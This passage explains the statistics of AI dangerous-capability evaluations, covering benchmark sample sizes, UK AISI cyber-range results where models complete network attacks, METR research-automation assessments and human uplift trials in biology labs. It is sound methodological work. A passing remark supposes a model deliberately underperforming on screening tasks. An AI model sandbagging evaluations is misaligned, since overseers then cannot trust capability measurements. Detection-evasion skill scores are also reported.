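| Test | Prompts | Power to detect a halving from 1% | No harm found if the rate is 1% | No harm found if the rate is 0.1% |
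|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench (a Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% | about 0% | 12.2% |

Comparing two models is hard because the expected number of harmful responses is small. On AdvBench, the worse model would give about five and the better one two or three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Having an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would require about 3,700 prompts per model. By contrast, 299 prompts with no harmful responses are enough to show with 95% confidence that a single model's rate is below 1%, and seven of the eight tests have at least that many prompts.

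Both jobs soon become impractical for rarer harms. Showing that a rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 prompts with no harmful responses. Kaur also considers two possible harm rates, one half the other. If 100,000 prompts produce no harmful responses, the odds that the model has the lower rate at least double only if the higher rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for harms rarer than that, evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

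These figures depend only on the size of each test and on assumed harm rates, so they don't rank the tests by quality. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. In expensive agent tests, ten failures in ten runs still put a useful upper limit on one model's success rate, but ten runs each rarely show which of two similar models is more dangerous.

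### The UK institute's cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10, according to The Decoder. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. That version was also the first model to complete a second range, the industrial control system Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

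The Last Ones was then at a good level of difficulty for measuring these models, but ten runs per model were too few to rank them. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally able, a gap at least as large as 3 against 6 would arise by chance 37% of the time. AISI also recorded how many of the 32 steps each model completed, and both leading models averaged around 22. The step count shows progress even when a model rarely finishes, but the steps can't count as separate trials because they depend on one another.

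AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The control, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt.

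This result shows beyond reasonable doubt that the newer models are better at attacking this network than the older one. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra were equally good at it, there would be only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of even twelve successes for Astra and five failures for Sol. But the runs don't show how much better the newer models are. Astra's twelve successes in a row put its success rate above 78% with 95% confidence, so its ability is at least 1.3 units above the difficulty of the range if the discrimination is 1. It could be 2 units above or 10, and the runs on Zero Energy set no upper limit for the other new model either.

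A range of intermediate difficulty would show how far GPT-5.6 Sol falls short. The Decoder reports that the model nearly completes The Last Ones, so its level is somewhere between that range and the one it never solves. A network it could take over about half the time would measure its level much more precisely and help evaluators see when weaker models reach the same level.

A harder range would show how far ahead the new models are. Suppose AISI built one two units harder than Zero Energy. A model 1.3 units above Zero Energy would pass it about a third of the time, and a model four units above Zero Energy would pass it 88% of the time. On Zero Energy itself, the same models would pass 79% and 98% of the time, and those rates are hard to tell apart in a dozen runs.

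The main constraint here is building the test range. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168, so twelve would cost roughly $2,000, but more runs would add little. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to last a lot longer. Evaluators should start building the next range while the strongest models still fail the current one.

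Time and cost can still distinguish models after their success rates reach 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The newer model is more efficient at this task, which matters for estimating how many attacks a criminal could afford, but efficiency on one network is weak evidence of whether a model could break into a harder one.

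### What the test conditions leave unknown

Making a test easier for a model makes its failures more reassuring and its successes less alarming. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results show what the models can do but not what the public could get them to do. Zero Energy had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The successes therefore don't show whether the models could take over the same network from outside, or with a security team responding.

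Limits on computing have the opposite effect. Each run on the earlier ranges had a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI found that Mythos Preview's results kept improving up to that limit and expected them to improve beyond it, so a failure on those ranges might have become a success with a larger budget.

A different set of tasks gives some idea of the new models' limits. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and published the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

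| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Because the challenges varied widely in difficulty, the easier ones could distinguish between the models, while the Elite ones provided an upper limit that Zero Energy could not. But the difficulty labels came from predictions, and both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels don't reliably reflect how hard the challenges are for AI. The Elite results are evidence about those particular targets, not necessarily about everything experts would call equally difficult.

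Irregular also tested narrower skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two were practically level on evading detection, at 52% and 51%. Evasion matters most when someone is watching the network, and the AISI ranges have no active defenders. Adding them would test the skill on which the newer model improved least.

AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. That view is reasonable, because missing the capability would be much worse than overstating it. Still, results from one network are not enough to show that a model meets the threshold, which refers to "many" real-world systems or to hardened targets in general. Irregular found serious new flaws in widely used software with GPT-6 Astra's help, but it found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets.

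### Combining a few tasks with other evidence

Some thresholds concern work that is too long or open-ended to test directly, such as automating AI research. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to get a quick upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's capabilities by running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but failed. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks to set a limit through tests alone.

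METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread detailed instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. Its results also fitted the existing trend in AI progress. These observations are more direct evidence about the threshold than another success on a software task would be, though they don't provide a statistical bound.

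For later models, METR relied more on information from the developer. Its evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026), drew mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR had ten business days of access to the model and added a few tasks of its own. METR also had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, and METR (2026) stated that this work was not meant to verify whether the model complied with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

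METR (2026) continued this approach in its November assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. It concluded that the model was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results can be checked. The main evidence was the model's strong performance on one task, a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, along with Anthropic's questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

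The contest separates models that differ in engineering skill, but it is weak evidence about full automation, because a model could excel at it and still be unable to choose a research direction. To rule out full automation, an evaluator needs tasks that an automated researcher would nearly always pass and that a model that is only an excellent engineer would often fail.

An evaluator can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying odds. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 20% chance that a model can automate research, or odds of 1 to 4. The model then fails a research task that a capable model would fail 30% of the time and a less capable one 90% of the time. The odds fall by a factor of three, to 1 to 12, or about 8%. If the evaluator also interviews researchers and hears answers that are twice as likely when the model is not capable, the odds fall to 1 to 24, or 4%.

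The second step is valid only if the interviews add independent evidence. If the researchers formed their opinions by watching the model fail similar tasks, most of that evidence is already in the first step. Scores on 212 benchmarks likewise contain far less information than scores on 212 unrelated tests would, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on many others.

Evidence from inside a company can be more informative than any short test, but outsiders may not be able to check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal information than the assessment of Mythos 5.2. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted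 evidence had several plausible interpretations.

People who accept the same estimate may still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's relevant autonomy threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed.

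### Rare but severe abilities

An evaluator who picks the tasks that seem most informative will spend most of the budget on abilities they already expect the model to have. But a model might be ordinary at most kinds of hacking and exceptional at one, or combine two harmless skills in a way nobody has tested. A task that tests for such an ability looks like a waste of money because the evaluator expects the model to fail it.

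Kaur argues that a clean result on one kind of prompt puts no limit on harm from other kinds, unless the evaluator has a reason to think they are alike. When Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This shows that the tests are narrow, but not that they miss real attacks, because the queries came mostly from ordinary use. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about biology, doubting that current methods would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

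Evaluators can use some of their tasks to test a wider range of areas without losing much precision. Moving 10 of 40 tasks away from the threshold raises the standard error of the ability estimate by at most 15%. But ten random tasks can easily miss a dangerous ability. If a model is dangerous in one area out of twenty, and the evaluator tries one task in each of ten random areas, the chance of testing the dangerous area is 50%. If the model would pass that task 70% of the time, the chance of seeing it succeed there falls to 35%.

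It is better to choose which areas to test by how much harm they could lead to, and to start each one with a screening task that is easy to run. Suppose a model with a dangerous ability would pass the screening task 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 30% of the time. A failure then divides the odds that the model has the ability by 14. A pass only about triples those odds, so the evaluator should follow it with harder tasks in the same area. A failure is less reassuring if the tools broke or the model was deliberately underperforming.

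With a budget of 40 tasks, it is reasonable to spend about 25 near the threshold, use ten to screen the areas with the worst possible consequences, and keep five to follow up surprises. The share for screening should be larger if missing a danger would be especially harmful or if experts disagree about where the danger lies. Even if the model fails all ten screening tasks, its average success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 26%, and the failures put no limit on abilities that none of the tasks requires.

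## Comparing people with AI help to people without it

A model that fails a dangerous task by itself may still help a person succeed at it, and a model that answers every question correctly may add little to what a person could find with a search engine. Many dangerous-capability evaluations therefore give the same task to two groups of people, one with the AI model and one with only ordinary tools. The difference between their results is called the uplift. Developers' policies often define danger in terms of uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out, for example, that OpenAI has promised to track whether its models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices.

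### Task difficulty and the number of people

Suppose AI help adds one unit to a person's ability on the Rasch scale, which multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. On a task that people pass half the time without help, the success rate rises to 73%. On a task that they pass 2% of the time, it rises only to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

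n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with help, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)².

| Success without help | Success with help | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 510 |
| 5% | 13% | 220 |
| 20% | 40% | 75 |
| 38% | 62% | 62 |
| 50% | 73% | 66 |
| 80% | 92% | 140 |
| 95% | 98% | 540 |

The AI help is equally strong in every row of the table. At the top, almost everyone fails with or without it (a floor effect), and at the bottom, almost everyone passes (a ceiling effect). The best task is slightly too hard for people without help, so that the two groups fall on either side of 50%.

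The choice of participants matters for the same reason. Suppose half the recruits have a 50% chance of success without help and a 74% chance with it, while the other half would almost certainly fail even with help. The overall success rates are then 25% without help and 37% with it, and the trial needs about 250 people per group instead of 66. A screening test could remove the second half, but the result would apply only to people who pass the screen. Recruiting biology graduates would also raise success rates on a hard task, but it wouldn't show what novices can do.

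Most early trials were far too small. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of this kind, four of which give no sample size. Others had 8, 10 or 25 people per group. If the result is pass or fail, a trial with 25 people per group has only a 41% chance of detecting the one-unit gain on a task with a 50% baseline, and a trial with 10 per group has about a 19% chance.

### The Active Site trial

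The research organisation Active Site ran a much larger trial, with 153 novices in a biology laboratory, but still too few people succeeded to compare the groups well. It randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from. The models had no safety classifiers enabled.

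*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the study's main outcome.

Based on pilot simulations, the researchers had expected success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. With a difference that large, 75 people per group would give 90% power in a one-sided test. Subject experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted 27% and 12%. The difference the researchers expected multiplies the odds of success by 2.9, close to the example above. But from a starting rate of 6.6%, the same multiplication gives only 17%, and detecting it with the same power would take about 156 people per group. The researchers calculated afterwards that the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling.

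Low completion therefore limits what the null result shows, especially about relative changes. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut completion by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The interval for the difference is much more informative. It runs from roughly −10 to +7 percentage points, so a gain as large as the forecasters' 15 points is very unlikely. The AI models of mid-2025 didn't enable a large share of novices to finish the work in eight weeks. They may still have raised completion from, say, 6% to 12%, which would matter if many people tried.

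The trial also measured how often novices succeed without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement, according to METR's post on the experiment. Researchers can use that figure to plan sample sizes for future trials. According to the post, such trials may underestimate what people could do outside them, because many participants are slow to learn how to use a model well. For example, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse.

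AI help made a much larger difference for tasks on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with science backgrounds and programming experience mostly did one longer task each. Asking each person many questions gives a precise result for those ten people, but not for novices in general. Answering questions is also the part of the work that an AI model can do almost alone, so this large uplift doesn't contradict the small one in the laboratory.

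### What partial progress adds

Most participants in the Active Site trial never completed the core tasks, but some got further than others. The researchers divided four of the five tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed each step, except the final step of one task.

The steps aren't independent, because the same people worked through them in order, so a group that starts more attempts tends to stay ahead at every later step. If the steps were independent, a result like that would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 trials. Under a model that allowed for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. After seeing how few people finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled success on all five tasks. It estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by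 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

One task, cell culture, was close to the ideal difficulty. 55.3% of people passed it without AI and 68.8% passed with AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. Even at this difficulty, a study would need about 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of this size in the pass rate.

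Together these results make some benefit likely, but people who are ahead on early steps may still be unable to finish. If AI mainly helps people get started, it will improve their results on early milestones without helping them complete the task.

The way researchers score a milestone can also mislead them. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND examined the trial's notebooks and AI conversations. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) explain that the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as passing one step that required no hands-on skill. According to the participants' notebooks, only 29 had, in their last attempt, used an approach that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task. On the original count, they were 21% of those who passed the step, which made laboratory skill look like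 the main obstacle. On the corrected count, up to 41% of those who passed the step completed the task.

The AI models had often given wrong advice at that step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the null result is weak evidence about current models. Their work also suggests that scoring would be better if a milestone counted as passed only when the person's work would allow the next step to succeed.

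### METR's fixed-task pilot

Trials of AI help in software have a different problem, which is finding people who will work without AI. In METR's first study, which used data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own work, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The study found that AI tools made the developers about 20% slower. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools.

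Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many more developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Developers who expect the most from AI are the most likely to refuse, so the experiment probably underestimates the speed-up. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long they spent on each task. METR expects these problems to grow as AI improves.

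METR's pilot, published on 30 November 2026, avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them all eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Participants needed about 4.4 hours with Fable 5 to match eight hours with Opus 4.6, which METR reports as a 1.8-fold speed-up. The script's running time is also a good outcome for a small trial. Nearly everyone can speed up a script a little, so every participant contributes a graded result instead of a pass or fail.

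When progress has nearly stopped, a small gain in performance can look like a large time saving. Suppose people using the older model make the script run only 2% faster between 4.4 hours and eight. If people using a newer model have a script that runs 2% faster than the other group's at 4.4 hours, they have already matched that group's eight-hour result, which counts as a 1.8-fold speed-up. Evaluators should therefore report the difference in final performance alongside the time saved.

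The other uncertainty comes from the choice of task. Suppose the true speed-up varies between research tasks with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a natural-log scale. Even with unlimited participants, a speed-up of 1.8 on one task would be compatible with a typical speed-up of 0.7 to 4.8. The same average over four tasks would narrow the range to between 1.1 and 2.9. An evaluator should therefore spread the sessions over several tasks instead of adding participants to one. The pilot's task, optimising a script, also has a clear measure of success, so its result is weak evidence about research in which people first have to decide what to try.

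Comparing two models doesn't show how much better people do with either one than without AI. If a danger threshold is defined by that improvement, people using at least one model in the chain of comparisons still have to be compared with a group working without AI.

### Planning for the smallest effect of concern

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a common standard for trials of harmful uplift. They recommend three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the AI model alone, and people with the AI model. Testing the model alone shows whether people contribute anything or merely pass on its answers. The main measure is the uplift ratio:

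U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

The researchers should choose the smallest value of U that would be a safety concern, for example 5, and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. The usual target is 80%, but missing a danger can do far more harm than a false alarm. Going from 80% to 95% requires about 66% more people. The next table shows how many people this takes for a pass-or-fail task with Active Site's baseline of 6.6%.

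| Smallest ratio of concern | Success with AI | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 32 | 53 |
| 3 | 20% | 99 | 164 |
| 2 | 13% | 318 | 526 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 1,087 | 1,800 |

By this standard, the Active Site trial was large enough to detect a fivefold increase, and its interval excludes an increase that large, but it was much too small to detect a doubling. If each person worked the same 156 hours at an assumed $25 an hour, a trial with 526 people per group would cost about $4.1 million in wages alone, while Active Site's whole trial cost $1.9 million. Reaching 95% power is cheap for a fivefold effect, because the laboratory and staff cost about the same for 64 people as for 106. It is probably unaffordable for a doubling of a rare outcome, so researchers would need to measure a different outcome or set an easier task.

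The ratio U has two weaknesses. On a task that half the people pass without AI, it can't exceed 2, so a trial on the most informative kind of task could never reach a threshold of 5. The ratio can also become infinite because of one person. This happens if none of 20 people succeed without AI and one of 20 succeeds with it, even though that person could just as easily have been in the other group. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest level of scrutiny. Odds ratios avoid the ceiling, and absolute success rates show how many people could do harm, so a trial should report both.

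Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to run an equivalence test before claiming that AI has no effect, because a non-significant difference may only mean that the trial was small. Before seeing the results, the researchers must name the largest difference they would consider harmless. They can claim safety only if the whole interval, usually a 90% one, is within that limit. For Active Site's main outcome, the 90% interval runs from about −8 to +5.4 percentage points, so the result would have passed with a limit of ten points but not with a limit of five. An equivalence test summarizes the result much better than "no significant difference" does, and it needs no extra participants.

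Under the framework, evaluators would predict uplift from benchmark scores and use human trials only for spot checks, so they wouldn't need a new trial for every model. But METR notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties before the Active Site trial, which found no significant gain in completion. Evaluators would need many more trials, on comparable tasks, before they could trust such predictions.

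### Designs that need fewer people

The next table compares designs for detecting a one-unit gain with 80% power. It assumes a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two results in the crossover, and between the pre-test and the outcome.

| Design | Total people |
|---|---|
| Two groups, 2% baseline | 1,030 |
| Two groups, 50% baseline | 132 |
| The same, adjusted for a pre-test | 99 |
| Two groups, five evenly used levels of progress | 98 |
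| Crossover, 50% baseline | 33 |

In a **crossover** design, each person does one task with AI and a similar one without it, in random order. Differences in skill between people largely cancel out. The 33 people make two attempts each, for a total of 66, half the 132 needed without a crossover.

When the same people work first with AI and then without it, the first half of the session can affect the second. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for 12 fraction problems, then removed it without warning. These participants solved 57% of the next three problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. A replication with 667 people and a pre-test found a smaller gap, 71% against 77%.

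In a crossover, half the participants would have AI first and then work without it. With gaps like those Liu and colleagues measured, the average score without AI would be 3 to 8 percentage points too low, and AI would look more helpful than it is. Learning could have the opposite effect if people keep skills they picked up from the AI. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues found no evidence of this among 573 consultants who used ChatGPT for data science tasks (*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*). But crossovers are a poor choice for long practical tasks, because someone who has spent weeks learning a laboratory technique can't attempt it afresh. They suit short tasks better, especially comparisons of two AI models, where nobody has to give up AI halfway through.

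Researchers can give participants a short skill test, or pre-test, before assigning them to groups. Adjusting the results for those scores removes some of the luck of group assignment, just as the luck corrections in poker remove some of the luck of the cards. A correlation of 0.5 between the pre-test and the outcome reduces the number of participants needed by a quarter, while a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%. The method takes little effort and introduces little risk if the researchers fix the adjustment in advance. It can't fix a trial in which almost everyone fails, though, because nine successes among 153 people leave very little variation for a pre-test to explain.

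**Graded milestones** reduce the required sample size most when few people finish the task. If participants spread evenly over five levels of progress, and AI multiplies the odds of passing each level by 2.7, the trial needs 49 people per group. With the same effect and a pass-or-fail result at a 2% baseline, it needs about 510. This reduction depends on AI helping as much with the last step as with the first, which the Active Site results give some reason to doubt. A sensible plan is to use the milestones to detect an effect and still report how many people finished.

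When a trial tests several AI models, they can all be compared with the same group of people working without AI. With four models, that group should be twice as large as each group using AI. The trial then needs 44% fewer people than four separate trials of the same precision.

A small pilot with people who don't have AI can show whether a task is roughly the right difficulty. If one of 20 succeeds, the 95% interval for the baseline success rate runs from 1% to 24%. That interval is too wide to set the size of the main trial, but it is enough to reject the task if the aim was a baseline near 40%. The pilot should use the same kind of people and the same time limit as the trial.

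When an outcome requires success on several tasks, errors in the planned pass rates multiply. If people pass each of three independent tasks two-thirds as often as expected, the share who pass all three falls to 30% of the planned figure. That alone would reduce Active Site's expected 18.8% to 5.6%. With a limited budget, it would be better to pilot each task separately, choose one with a baseline pass rate of 20–50% as the main outcome, and treat completion of the whole sequence as a secondary outcome.
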